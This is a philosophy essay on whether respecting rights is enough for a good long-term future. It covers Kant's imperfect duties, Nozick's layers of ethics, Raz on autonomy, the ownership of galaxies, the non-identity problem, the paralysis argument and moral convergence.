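Some of the goods he lists are also hard to secure by assigning people to provide them, because they depend on how those people feel. A father who does everything the law requires of him, but resents it, may raise a healthy child who never feels loved. A general duty to care could produce much knowledge and save many beautiful buildings, but it would be a less reliable source of love.

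Carlsmith adds, in another footnote, that working for liberal norms is itself a form of active striving. Someone has to pay the police, train judges and argue with people who want to abolish elections. Liberal societies also need hard power against those who refuse to cooperate. Pauer-Studer (2001), in *Liberalism, Perfectionism, and Civic Virtue*, considers the related worry that a state under the rule of law depends on moral attitudes that it cannot produce. She points out that Rawls recognised this dependence, since he held that a just society stays stable only if most of its members acquire a sense of justice as they grow up.

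People who want restraint to last therefore have to promote it, so they can't dismiss actively promoting a value as foreign to their view. But they could promote restraint without promoting joy. A population might conscientiously protect one another's rights for a thousand years and have little joy in their lives.

### Kant's two kinds of duty

In *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant considers a world in which everyone practises restraint and nobody does more. He describes a man whose life is going well and who sees others struggling with hardships he could relieve. The man will take nothing from them and does not envy them, but he has no wish to contribute to their welfare. Kant grants that the human race could survive if everyone thought this way, and he thinks it would do better than in a world where people chatter about sympathy and benevolence but cheat when they can.

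One of Kant's objections is that the man couldn't consistently will that everyone should live by his rule, because he will sometimes need help himself. This objection has less force against the strong, who need less help. Kant remarks, in a note on the golden rule, that many people would gladly agree to receive no help if that excused them from giving any. A group as capable as the paperclip-lovers could probably accept those terms and never regret it.

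Kant's other objection applies whatever the man needs, because it rests on the principle that every rational being exists as an end in itself and must never be treated merely as a means. A lying promise breaks this rule because the victim cannot agree to what the liar is doing to her. The man in the example tells no lies and robs nobody, so he does not use anyone. But Kant says his conduct agrees only negatively with humanity as an end in itself. If another person is an end in herself, her ends ought "as far as possible" to be mine too. I therefore have to avoid interfering with her and also care to some extent whether she achieves her ends.

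Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties explains how these requirements differ. A perfect duty rules out particular acts, such as making a lying promise or attacking someone's freedom or property, and people can fulfil it completely by never doing them. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leaves her much freedom in how to pursue it. One woman may teach neighbours' children to read, while another gives money to a hospital. No child can complain that the second woman owed him lessons. But someone who never helps anybody has not adopted others' happiness as an end.

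Kant includes an imperfect duty to oneself to develop one's talents. He thinks that neglecting them might be consistent with maintaining humanity as an end but not with advancing it. This duty matters for knowledge and beauty, since many people who produce these goods do so by developing their abilities rather than by helping anyone in particular.

Kant therefore adds a duty that falls on each agent, which Carlsmith's argument lacks. Like Carlsmith's niceness, this duty is to help others pursue their own permissible ends, whether those are music or paperclips, so it differs from the duty an enthusiast for joy and beauty might want. In the world where the last conscious owner has died, nobody is left to help or to have a duty. Kant's argument covers how to treat the people who exist, but it is much less clear that it implies a duty to make sure there will be any.

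### Nozick's higher layers

In his early work, Nozick used Kant's language of ends in themselves only to say what we must not do to people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we honour others by not sacrificing them to our ends. In his last book, *Invariances* (2001), he kept this principle as one part of ethics and placed other parts above it.

Bates (2011), in *how can we encourage ethics of caring*, sets out the four layers. The ethics of respect protects people's lives and property. The ethics of responsiveness consists of responding to the inherent value of others by supporting it and helping it flourish. The ethics of caring ranges from ordinary concern to love for all people, and perhaps for all living creatures. The highest layer, which Nozick calls the ethics of Light, consists of being a vehicle of truth, beauty, goodness and holiness. It comes closest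 to the goods on Carlsmith's list, since truth and beauty are not forms of anyone's welfare.

In Nozick's account, each higher layer of ethics builds on those below and should violate them minimally, if at all. A man who steals his neighbour's savings to fund an orphanage doesn't reach the ethics of caring by skipping the layers below it. The words "minimally, if at all" leave some room for a caring person to cross a boundary, and Nozick would need a further rule to determine when.

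For Nozick, only the ethics of respect may be backed by force. The higher layers are for "a person's own individual choice and development". In *Robert Nozick’s Final Interview*, he told Julian Sanchez that respect is the most important level and that enforcing anything further would conflict with it by interfering with people's voluntary choices. He added that everyone benefits from a protected area of free action, even those who never use some of its freedoms.

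In the Mises Review's *A Substitute for Knowing* (2001), David Gordon suggested that the rule that a society should enforce only respect may be one of Nozick's personal ideals. If so, a society that taxes people to support the poor merely doesn't share his taste. To condemn the tax, Nozick has to show that the rule belongs to the ethics of respect. His answer in the interview suggests that he thought it did, since he described enforcing more as a lack of respect. But he also admitted that others rank the levels differently. He suspected that nearly everyone wants the state to enforce whatever they consider most important, and that defenders of the welfare state disagree with libertarians about what that is.

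Sanchez (2011), in *A Postscript on Nozick*, finds the later view less stark than the earlier one. If ethics includes caring for the poor, then a state that taxes the rich to help them may, unlike a common thief, be enforcing a genuine ethical obligation, even if it wrongs the taxpayers. He also thinks the bottom layer may require more help than Nozick noticed. Its core principle is that a group should extend cooperation to another group when it can benefit them without making itself worse off. Suppose that schooling for the children of a poor district costs a rich one 10 units, and that trade with the educated adults later brings the rich district 15. The rich district gains 5 overall, so its help could count as mutual benefit. This argument does not cover people who will never have anything to trade.

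Nozick's later scheme thus coherently combines restraint with active care. He and Kant differ over someone who lives entirely on the bottom layer, taking nothing from others and giving them nothing. Kant holds that this person has failed in a duty, though no court should punish him. Nozick calls the higher layers matters of personal choice or ideal, which suggests that the person has missed something admirable but has not failed in a duty.

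### Freedom with nothing to choose

Most defenders of restraint object to coercion largely because they want people to run their own lives. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz starts from the same value and argues that anyone who holds it should want much more than the absence of coercion.

For Raz, an autonomous person is partly the author of her own life. Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* that this requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Two of Raz's examples show why the options matter. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole where he will spend the rest of his life, with enough food and nothing to decide except when to eat, sleep or scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a carnivorous animal that hunts her, so every choice she makes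 is about staying alive. Nobody has coerced, robbed or deceived either of them, so nobody has violated the standard of restraint, but they lack the options they would need to shape their own lives.

Other people have to create many of the options that would help. Someone can design houses alone, but she can be an architect only in a society that recognises the profession. Marriage also depends on a shared social framework, which two people can't create just by living together. Raz concludes that people have duties to tolerate one another, to help one another develop the inner capacities for an autonomous life, and to provide everyone with an adequate range of options. These duties, he says, go "far beyond" non-interference (quoted in Floyd 2016, *Raz on practical reason and political morality*). He also thinks that governments may raise taxes to fulfil them, and that minority ways of life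 may deserve disproportionate support.

The options also have to be worth choosing. Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it to pursue something good, so someone who loses the freedom to be cruel to animals loses nothing that matters. By the same reasoning, someone who could choose only among ten thousand kinds of paperclip would be little better off than the Man in the Pit.

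This step has attracted criticism. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, a recent reassessment, concludes that Raz goes too far in claiming that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good and that bad options don't affect its value. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need access to bad options to have an adequate choice. A woman who turns down bribes at work has perhaps made honesty her own in a way she couldn't have if nobody had offered her any. But the main argument survives these criticisms, because even if some bad options are useful, a person who has only bad or pointless ones still lacks what makes choice worth having.

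Floyd's objection is more troubling because it starts from Raz's own account of value. Raz thinks many pairs of goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. A person choosing between such goods can reasonably follow her tastes and existing commitments. Suppose she loves opera and has no interest in a small puppet theatre tradition that will die out without public money. By Raz's standards, she makes no mistake if she votes to spend the money on opera. If most of her fellow citizens also prefer something else, the tradition dies out, and they lose an option that Raz thinks they had a duty to provide. Floyd concludes that people who are perfectly reasonable on Raz's theory will probably fall short of what Raz's political morality requires.

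Floyd directs the objection only at Raz, and someone with another theory of reasons might insist that the opera lover owes the puppeteers something. But Floyd's example also complicates Carlsmith's requirement. A world could be full of agents who each care deeply about some good and still lose many goods, because each agent looks after only the ones she cares about. Preserving a wide range of goods also requires enough people to care about things they don't personally enjoy.

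### Caring without maximizing

The philosophers Samuel Scheffler and Johann Frick describe a way of caring about humanity that doesn't require people to create as much joy as possible. That requirement can seem to follow if joy is good and people should care about it, but it would turn active care into the total view, on which leaving billions of galaxies empty is a loss.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He also considers a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile, so nobody dies early but humanity ends when the last people die. Scheffler conjectures that many of us would still lose heart. Searching for a cure for cancer would seem less worthwhile, and so might much scholarship and art. If he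 is right, people already care a great deal about whether others will live after them, even when this makes no difference to how long they or anyone they know will live.

Scheffler connects this with what it means to value something. A person who values a friendship or an old wood normally sees reason to preserve it. She doesn't usually conclude that she should make as many friends or plant as many trees as she can. She is attached to this particular friend and this particular wood, and she shows it by looking after them.

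Frick applies a similar thought to humanity in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) and contrasts two reasons for wanting it to survive. Someone might want humanity to survive because that allows more happy lives, and more happy lives are better. Or she might think humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that helping to sustain it is the fitting response to that value.

These reasons can favour different futures. Humanity might live on a single planet for a billion years, or it might settle ten thousand planets of the same size but last only a million years. If every planet holds equally many people with equally good lives, the shorter future contains ten times as much happiness. Someone who wants to maximize the number of happy lives must choose it, but someone who values humanity and wants it to continue could choose the longer one without regarding the empty planets as a failure. She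 could still regret a peaceful extinction, whereas the minimalists could regret it only for the sake of those whom humanity might have helped.

This kind of care also has limits. Scheffler's conjecture is about the feelings of people like us, and the paperclip-lovers might lose heart if they thought paperclip production would cease. Their despair wouldn't show that paperclips have value, so ours can't by itself show that humanity does. Humanity could also survive without much joy, since people could go on having children in a world that had become very dull. Anyone who values humanity partly for its capacities for love and discovery has reason to protect those capacities too.

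Attachment also helps more with keeping old goods than with finding new ones. Wall argues that an environment that supports autonomy is partly conservative, which puts it in tension with markets that destroy old trades and with welcoming every new technology. A weaver who has built her life around her craft loses something when it disappears, even if a better-paid trade replaces it. But a society that protected every established craft might never have allowed the first film studio to open. Active care includes increasing what is valuable as well as cherishing it, and Scheffler and Frick say less about how much we should increase it.

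### What good people do and what they owe

A defender of restraint can accept nearly all of this and say that it describes good lives rather than duties. Nozick took this position in his interview. He said that libertarian principles were about what people may force one another to do, that libertarians had never claimed this enforceable part was all of ethics, and that a person could have far higher aspirations.

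Pauer-Studer defends a more egalitarian version of the reply. She agrees that compassion and friendliness make a society better, but thinks they belong to personal morality and that a state should give them room without trying to enforce them. She cites Kant, who thought the worst despotism imaginable was a government that treated its citizens as children and decided for them how they should be happy. Even Thomas Hurka, who thinks governments should promote human excellence, concedes that excellence is largely "active and inner". Officials who force it on people tend to spoil the motives that would have made it excellent.

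This is a strong case against compulsory virtue, but a person can owe something that others may not take by force. A son who never visits his dying father breaks no law, and the police should not make him go, but most people would say he has failed his father. Many duties of this kind are what Kant called imperfect duties, and the reply doesn't show that there are none. A defender of restraint may reserve the word "owe" for what a particular person can claim as her right, so that nobody owes the world a song. She must then either explain what is wrong with a man who helps no one or accept that there is nothing wrong with him.

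Active care does not always depend on the inner state of the person who provides it. A taxpayer who dislikes music can pay for a concert hall as effectively as one who loves it. Pauer-Studer thinks a liberal state may tax people to support art because art is valuable, as long as it respects everyone's basic rights. She finds it odd that Rawls would fund opera houses only if they served equal liberty or the long-term interests of the worst off, when the value of art is the obvious reason to fund them. Nozick would object that the tax itself violates a right. People who reject compulsory virtue can therefore still disagree about how much care a state may pay for.

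The reply doesn't weaken Carlsmith's argument, since he claimed only that a good future needs agents who care. If care is wholly optional, whether the future contains much joy depends on how many people choose to provide it. Pauer-Studer admits that this may seem too uncertain a basis for a good society, but she accepts the uncertainty for the sake of autonomy. She expects some disappointments but no disaster. This seems reasonable for the democratic societies she has in mind, because most of their citizens already love their children and enjoy music, and will continue to do so without being told to.

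Her confidence is harder to share if such people are becoming rare. If ten thousand people can teach the violin, an imperfect duty allows any one of them to give it up for sailing. But if only one person can still play, and a child has asked her for lessons, the same duty gives her much less freedom to refuse.

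## What restraint says about unclaimed resources and future people

Restraint is easiest to apply where people already exist and own things, because we know whose property we must not take. But most people who might live in the long-run future do not exist yet, and nobody owns the galaxies where they might live. Anyone who thinks restraint is enough has to explain how unowned things come to belong to someone, and what living people owe to people who do not yet exist and may never do so.

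### Taking what nobody owns

John Locke gave the classic account of first ownership in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that people own their labour, and that someone who mixes her labour with an unowned thing, by gathering acorns or ploughing a field, makes it hers. She may take only what she can use before it spoils, and she must leave "enough, and as good" for others, a requirement philosophers call the Lockean proviso. Someone who drinks from a river meets the proviso because the next thirsty person still has a whole river.

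Nozick doubted that labour could create ownership in this way. He asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea, he pointed out, seems to lose the juice rather than gain the sea. But Nozick kept a version of the proviso, so whether anyone could come to own the galaxies depends heavily on how strictly we read it.

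The supply is large but finite. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) distinguishes the part of the universe that we can observe from the part that we can still affect, which contains about twenty billion galaxies. Suppose people claim these galaxies one at a time. Whoever claims the last one leaves nothing for the next person, so she breaks the strict proviso. The claimant before her therefore left behind a galaxy that nobody was free to take, so he broke it too. Nozick pointed out that the same reasoning applies to every earlier claimant, back to the first. If the proviso protects everyone's chance to become an owner, nobody may permanently own anything that will one day run out.

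Nozick therefore adopted a weaker proviso, which lets a person take an unowned thing if this leaves others no worse off than if it had stayed open to everyone's use. On this view, losing the chance to claim the thing themselves is not in itself an injustice to them. Nobody benefits from a distant galaxy at present, so a company with the fastest probes could claim nearly all twenty billion and leave everyone now alive as well off as before. Nozick also thought that the owner of a desert's only remaining waterhole may not charge whatever he likes. His proviso might therefore restrict the company later, but only if people came to need the galaxies as badly as travellers in a desert need water.

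G. A. Cohen objected in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick compares private ownership with too few alternatives. Suppose two farmers each get 10 sacks of grain a year from open land. One of them fences all of it, organizes the work better, pays the other farmer 11 sacks and keeps 25. The hired farmer has gained a sack, so Nozick's proviso permits the fence. But if the hired farmer had fenced the land first, he might have had the 25 sacks himself, and if the two had owned it together, they might have had 18 each. Nozick needs a reason why arriving first should settle who gets the gains, and such a reason is harder to find when one company could take twenty billion galaxies by launching a year before its rivals.

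### Two galaxies each

Left-libertarians, such as Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but think everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. If we divide twenty billion galaxies among the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive, each person gets about 2.4 galaxies.

On one version of the view, people may claim as many galaxies as they like if they pay the full rental value into a fund that everyone shares equally, so nobody has to own a galaxy to benefit. Suppose the paperclip-lovers claim 19 billion galaxies, and their rivals would have paid 10 units a year for each. The paperclip-lovers would owe 190 billion units a year, or about 23 for every living person. This income would greatly help Hanson's retired humans, who were safe only if they owned something that richer bidders wanted. Otsuka would instead divide resources so that people have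 equal opportunities for wellbeing, which gives more to someone whose disability makes a good life more expensive. His approach requires a view about what makes a life go well, while the rental scheme needs only market prices.

Both schemes also depend on who is entitled to a share. Equal shares for the hundred billion inhabitants of common-sense utopia would come to a fifth of a galaxy each, while equal shares for ten trillion people over the whole future would come to 0.002 of a galaxy each. If every new person received a share at birth, a group could enlarge its holdings by having more children or copying digital minds. If only people alive on a certain date received shares, everyone born later would have to rent or inherit resources.

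Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the essay on practical proposals in the *Better Futures* series, raises many of these questions without claiming to answer them. It also asks what to do about people who don't value owning distant stars, how many star systems to leave as nature reserves, and whether owners may create beings that suffer terribly. It suggests that the default rule is reasonably likely to be "seizers keepers", where whichever country or company grabs the resources first keeps them indefinitely. Forethought considers this very unlikely to be the best method and thinks it could squander almost all the value the future might have had.

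The seizure of unclaimed resources would matter long before anyone reached another galaxy. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the earth. A country that briefly led in technology could capture much of that energy and outgrow every rival without attacking any of them. If Nozick's proviso is correct, the rivals would have no grounds for complaint as long as they lived as well as before.

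Current law leaves it unclear who may claim resources in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty over it, using it or occupying it. It also makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. But the treaty does not explicitly mention private property, and Forethought considers it unclear which private uses would violate it. Since 2015, US law has let companies own what they extract from asteroids. A country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice.

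Forethought would prefer to delay the decision. One proposal is for new space laws to require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims to own anything there. Another is to make early arrangements expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years because the earth "belongs always to the living generation". Expiry dates would stop the first claimants from binding everyone who came later, but a 19-year term would end long before settlers reached the nearest large galaxy, a voyage of more than two million years. Delay would also put some resources permanently beyond use, because the expansion of the universe slowly carries galaxies out of reach.

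### People who would not otherwise exist

Reserving a share for unborn people assumes that they can have claims on us. Sometimes this is easy to accept. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. Leaving the glass harms the child even though she was born long afterwards, so a rule against wounding people protects her too.

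Unlike the glass, large policies affect who is born. Parfit describes a society deciding whether to conserve or deplete its resources. Depletion would make life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse for a long time, though still worth living. The choice would also change where people worked, whom they met and when they had children. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child, because the child comes from a different egg and sperm. After a few centuries, nobody alive in the depleted world would have existed if the society had conserved.

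Suppose people born three centuries later would score 40 for quality of life under depletion and 90 under conservation. A woman who scores 40 cannot complain that depletion made her 50 points worse off, because under conservation she would never have been born and other people would have scored 90. If an act can wrong someone only by making her worse off, a society that chooses depletion wrongs none of these people. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

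Nozick's proviso has the same problem, because it depends on whether people are worse off. Suppose the company that claimed the galaxies fills them with poor colonies and keeps most of what the colonists produce. No colonist is worse off than if the galaxies had stayed unowned, because she would then never have existed.

A defender of rights can reply that some rights protect people from a kind of treatment, whether or not it leaves them worse off overall. James Woodward made this reply in 1986 with the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved the man's life but still violated his right to equal treatment. Similarly, people might have a right not to be brought into the world as slaves, or with only poisoned water to drink, even if they could not have existed in any other condition.

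Parfit answered that people in such conditions might be glad to be alive and might waive the right. Some might, but nobody can ask them beforehand. An example from Gregory Kavka also suggests that gladness isn't enough. A couple conceives a child only because a rich man has paid to own it as a slave. The child may grow up to value his life, but the sale would still be an outrage.

Rights against bad conditions can therefore rule out the poor colonies, and also depletion if it leaves people below a decent minimum. Suppose the minimum is a wellbeing level of 50. Depletion that leaves future people at 40 then violates their rights. But if it leaves them at 60, it violates nobody's rights, even though different people could have lived at 90 without it. Raising the minimum to 90 would rule out this policy too, but it would also imply that nearly every parent in history wronged their children by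 having them. And a minimum set at any level still gives no one a right to be created.

### A trip to buy milk

Rights that protect future people might also forbid far too much. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue that ordinary beliefs about harm, combined with the long-run effects of ordinary acts, imply that we should do as little as possible. They regard this conclusion as absurd and use it to challenge those beliefs.

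Suppose you drive to the supermarket and slow the traffic by a second or two. One of the drivers you delay is going to conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, so even a few milliseconds can change which one fertilizes the egg. Every trip therefore has a significant chance of changing a conception. If it does, the new child grows up, slows other people down and perhaps has children of her own. The differences multiply until your trip has helped determine who most people are.

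Some of these people will cause deaths. According to figures MacAskill and Mogensen cite, an American motorist has three to four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so about one motorist in a hundred is involved in a fatal accident. Suppose your trip eventually replaces 100,000 future motorists with 100,000 different ones. If each fatal accident involves one of them and kills one person, the new motorists will cause about 1,000 deaths that would not otherwise have happened. Your trip will also prevent about 1,000 deaths that the original motorists would have caused.

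Someone who judges acts only by their outcomes can let the deaths you would cause by driving cancel out against the equal number you would prevent. Most people who believe in constraints can't do this, because they think the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to give someone else an equal benefit. This explains why you may not run over one person on a narrow path to reach five others before the tide drowns them. They also think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, so the deaths you would fail to prevent by staying at home count for less than the deaths you would cause by driving.

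They might hope to restore the balance by claiming that actively saving someone also counts for more than letting someone be saved. MacAskill and Mogensen reject that idea with an example. You can use a vial of medicine to save one person or leave it for somebody else, who will use it to save five. You should clearly leave it, even though you would then save nobody yourself.

The table shows how the trip scores, with staying at home as zero and each death prevented as one unit of good. The weights are invented.

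| Weight of each death caused | 1,000 deaths caused | 1,000 deaths prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,000 | +1,000 | 0 |
| 1.1 | −1,100 | +1,000 | −100 |
| 10 | −10,000 | +1,000 | −9,000 |

The milk is worth far less than one unit. Even rushing an injured child to hospital adds only one unit, which isn't enough to justify the drive at a weight of 1.1. MacAskill and Mogensen think it makes no difference that you don't know who will live or die. They imagine a pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns you a dollar and is about as likely to kill someone as to save someone. People who believe in constraints would presumably refuse to roll, and MacAskill and Mogensen think driving to the supermarket is very similar.

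### Is anyone responsible for this?

Most people will protest that they aren't responsible for unforeseeable accidents centuries from now. The philosopher James Lenman holds that agents should ordinarily ignore such consequences. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that it is hard to say what makes a consequence unforeseeable. A consequence can't count as unforeseeable just because its probability falls below some fixed level. Suppose pressing a button will give you a small benefit, but the chance that it will kill one person is just below that level. If you were about to press it and learned that it would instead kill a million people with the same probability, surely you should think again.

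It also doesn't seem to help that other people's choices come between your trip and the deaths. A dealer who sells weapons to a murderous dictator shares in the killing, even though the dictator gives the orders and could have bought the weapons elsewhere. But the dealer knows what the weapons are for. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an online critique, describes a case closer to the trip for milk, in which a driver cuts off a man who is on his way to rob a bank. This delays the robbery by a few minutes and somewhat changes how it goes, but the driver has not harmed its victims. That conclusion is persuasive when the same people would have been robbed anyway, but less clearly so when the trip changes who dies.

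The non-identity problem offers at most a partial escape. People who owe their existence to your trip are not worse off because of it, but a motorist who exists because of you may kill someone who would have been born anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected exists only because of what you did. Anyone who accepts Woodward's reply to Parfit also loses much of this escape, because on his view an act can wrong someone without making her worse off.

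Sitting still might count as doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until she suffocates, you have not merely allowed her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen think such cases are unusual. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh (2020) adds in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* that even if the objection succeeded, it would help defenders of constraints little. Every option would then involve doing harm, so they would presumably have to choose the one that does the least over the whole future. That would be about as demanding as the consequentialism they want to avoid.

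### A life in the service of posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that people who believe in constraints must either revise their beliefs about harm or devote themselves to the long-term future. On their current beliefs, buying milk is forbidden because its foreseeable benefits are tiny compared with its unforeseeable harms. Work to prevent human extinction, however, has possible benefits on the same scale as the harms. Suppose the side effects of a project to prevent pandemics give it the same score of −9,000, but the project raises by one in ten million the chance that a trillion more good lives will be lived. Its expected benefit is 100,000 good lives. If each counts for as much as a death prevented, the project is permissible.

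But the escape covers only acts that serve such a purpose. A researcher may make a trip to buy milk if it keeps her working, but a person with no such project may not. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that this is extraordinarily demanding. They add that defenders of constraints could then no longer complain that consequentialism asks too much. If they are right, someone who wanted only to avoid harming people would have to spend her life promoting good outcomes.

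According to the online critique, even this probably wouldn't work, because an act that makes a long future more likely also makes a long and terrible future more likely. Suppose nine of every ten additional futures are wonderful and the tenth is as bad as each of the others is good. If harm counts ten times as much as benefit, the harm outweighs the benefit by 10 to 9, and preventing extinction is forbidden. A reader asked whether work to reduce the risk of vast suffering would be exempt. It might be, because someone can try to make long futures less terrible without making them more likely. Another point in the critique is that having a child changes the future at least as much as driving to the shop does, yet few people who believe in constraints think having children is wrong. This suggests that most of them don't hold the beliefs about harm attributed to them in the argument, but it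 doesn't show what they should believe instead.

In her thesis, Unruh considers limiting the constraint to harms that are foreseeable or that follow directly from an act, so that a murderer's grandparents don't count as having done the killing. She thinks this limit is sensible but doesn't solve the problem of paralysis. She defends her alternative solution in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). She argues that if an act raises no individual's risk of harm, judged before anyone knows how things will turn out, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

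Suppose every future person has a 1% chance of dying on the road, whether or not you go out for milk. Your trip will change who dies, but it leaves each person's risk at 1%, so the thousand deaths it causes get no more weight than the thousand it prevents. They cancel out, and you may go because you want milk. If you bury leaky barrels of poison that raise each person's risk from 1% to 2%, the full constraint against causing harm still applies. This matches how people normally think about the two acts, and it does not require anyone to ignore distant victims.

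MacAskill and Mogensen had already criticized a similar proposal with an example about an ambulance. A town can buy an ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. All the residents are equally likely to be pedestrians or patients, so the purchase lowers everyone's risk of death. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong, because it seems to break the same constraint as running over the person on the path. The example is also a problem for Unruh, since the purchase raises nobody's risk. One possible answer is that the ambulance will eventually make a particular pedestrian's death nearly certain, and the town has arranged this in advance. Your trip for milk includes no such arrangement. Someone who finds this answer unconvincing could accept that the town may buy the ambulance, which seems easier to accept than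 a ban on leaving the house.

Unruh's condition does not clearly cover people whose existence depends on the act. Suppose a company is about to create a million minds, and nine in ten of them will live in agony. It is hard to say whose risk this raises, since none of them faced any risk before the company decided to make them. A reader of the online critique raised the same worry about factory-farmed animals. Each possible animal will almost certainly never exist, so its claim against the farmer looks extremely weak, even though the farmer is sure to create many animals that suffer. A right not to be brought into terrible conditions would cover both cases.

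### An unallocated galaxy

A fuller theory of rights can thus replace "seizers keepers" with equal shares or rents, protect future people from terrible conditions, and permit ordinary acts such as buying milk. Some of these changes rely on a view about what is good for people, since setting a decent minimum requires judging how well lives go. But people could agree that slavery and poisoned water fall below the minimum without agreeing on which lives are best.

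Suppose a council has adopted all these rules and still has one galaxy to allocate. It could settle a billion people who would live at 60, settle a billion different people who would live at 90, or leave the galaxy as a nature reserve. Both levels are above the minimum of 50, and everyone now alive has already received a full share. None of the three plans violates anyone's rights, and nobody has a right to be among the settlers.

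The council could let everyone vote. A defender of restraint may say that nobody can demand more than a fair vote, which is reasonable as an account of what people owe one another. But the theory of rights establishes only that a voter may choose any of the three options. To choose well, she still has to decide whether lives at 90 are a reason to prefer one set of strangers to another, and whether any number of happy settlers is worth the loss of a wilderness.

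## Whether a law-abiding world becomes good without anyone steering it

The voters with one galaxy left to allocate might choose well without anyone pressing them to. If free people under fair laws generally choose well, someone who wants a good future can mostly leave them alone, and actively promoting value matters less. Whether they choose well depends on what they come to want and on what happens when they bargain and compete.

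In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill still hold that a near-best future is a narrow target, but point out that narrow targets are sometimes hit. Very few ways of shaping a lump of metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Wings also evolved more than once without anyone aiming for them. The essay covers whether most people will come to aim at what is good overall, and what follows if only some people do or nobody does.

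Only the last case could show that restraint is enough by itself. In the other two, somebody is promoting value, and the law allows it. But if people promote value voluntarily, there is less reason to worry about who will do it.

In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them in more depth. He and Moorhouse call widespread convergence unlikely and trade "more realistic and promising", but they give no probability for either.

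### Will most people aim at the good?

The convergence Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind requires most people with power to reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and to want to act on it. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, she cares about the poor but not about doing what is best, whatever that turns out to be. They are looking for this second motive. A surprising number of their early readers thought that, under the right conditions, even a global dictator would work out what is best, come to want it and mostly achieve it.

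People today agree about a lot, but partly because they benefit from conforming. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until the United States government put intense pressure on it. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more. Two walkers who set off from the same spot in directions five degrees apart are less than a metre apart after ten metres, but nearly nine miles apart after a hundred miles.

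Past moral progress looks like better evidence. Over the last few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, extended civil rights and changed their attitudes to women. In the World Values Survey, people tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression than survival as their countries industrialize and then move to knowledge-based work. Most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago.

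Moorhouse and MacAskill think this evidence is weak. We judge the trend by modern values, which the trend itself produced, so history would probably look like progress to us wherever it had led. The trend may also have causes that won't last and don't reliably lead toward moral truth. Perhaps liberal values spread by luck, and would not have done so if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Perhaps liberal societies do better in industrial economies, an advantage that may disappear once human labour has no economic value. Or perhaps countries converge because shared values make trade easier and war less likely.

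The record of progress also looks more mixed on some moral views. A total utilitarian wants more happy people, and the United States would now have over a billion inhabitants if American women had never averaged fewer than four children. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and people now kill about 200 million chickens a day.

Much past progress came about because mistreated groups campaigned, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who will never exist unless we create them. Engineers could also design digital minds that enjoyed their servitude and never complained, even if it was bad for them. This is a persuasive reason for worry, because a major cause of past progress would be missing in these cases. Campaigning by the mistreated isn't the only cause of progress, though. Britain pressed many countries to abolish slavery, and most Britons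 had never been slaves. But they were helping people who could describe what was being done to them, and a contented digital servant wouldn't report any mistreatment.

### What reflection after advanced AI might change

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. AI systems might do it much better. With their help, a person could run billions of simulations of herself, each reflecting for millions of years from a different starting point. People who disagree about euthanasia only because they predict different effects might then agree.

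But people may not want to act on the results of reflection. Suppose you are choosing a birthday present for your partner, and you suspect that after ages of earnest reflection you would see no reason to give your partner's interests special weight. You would probably still buy the present. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and people may use AI advisers in the same way. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may also fail to persuade them now. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

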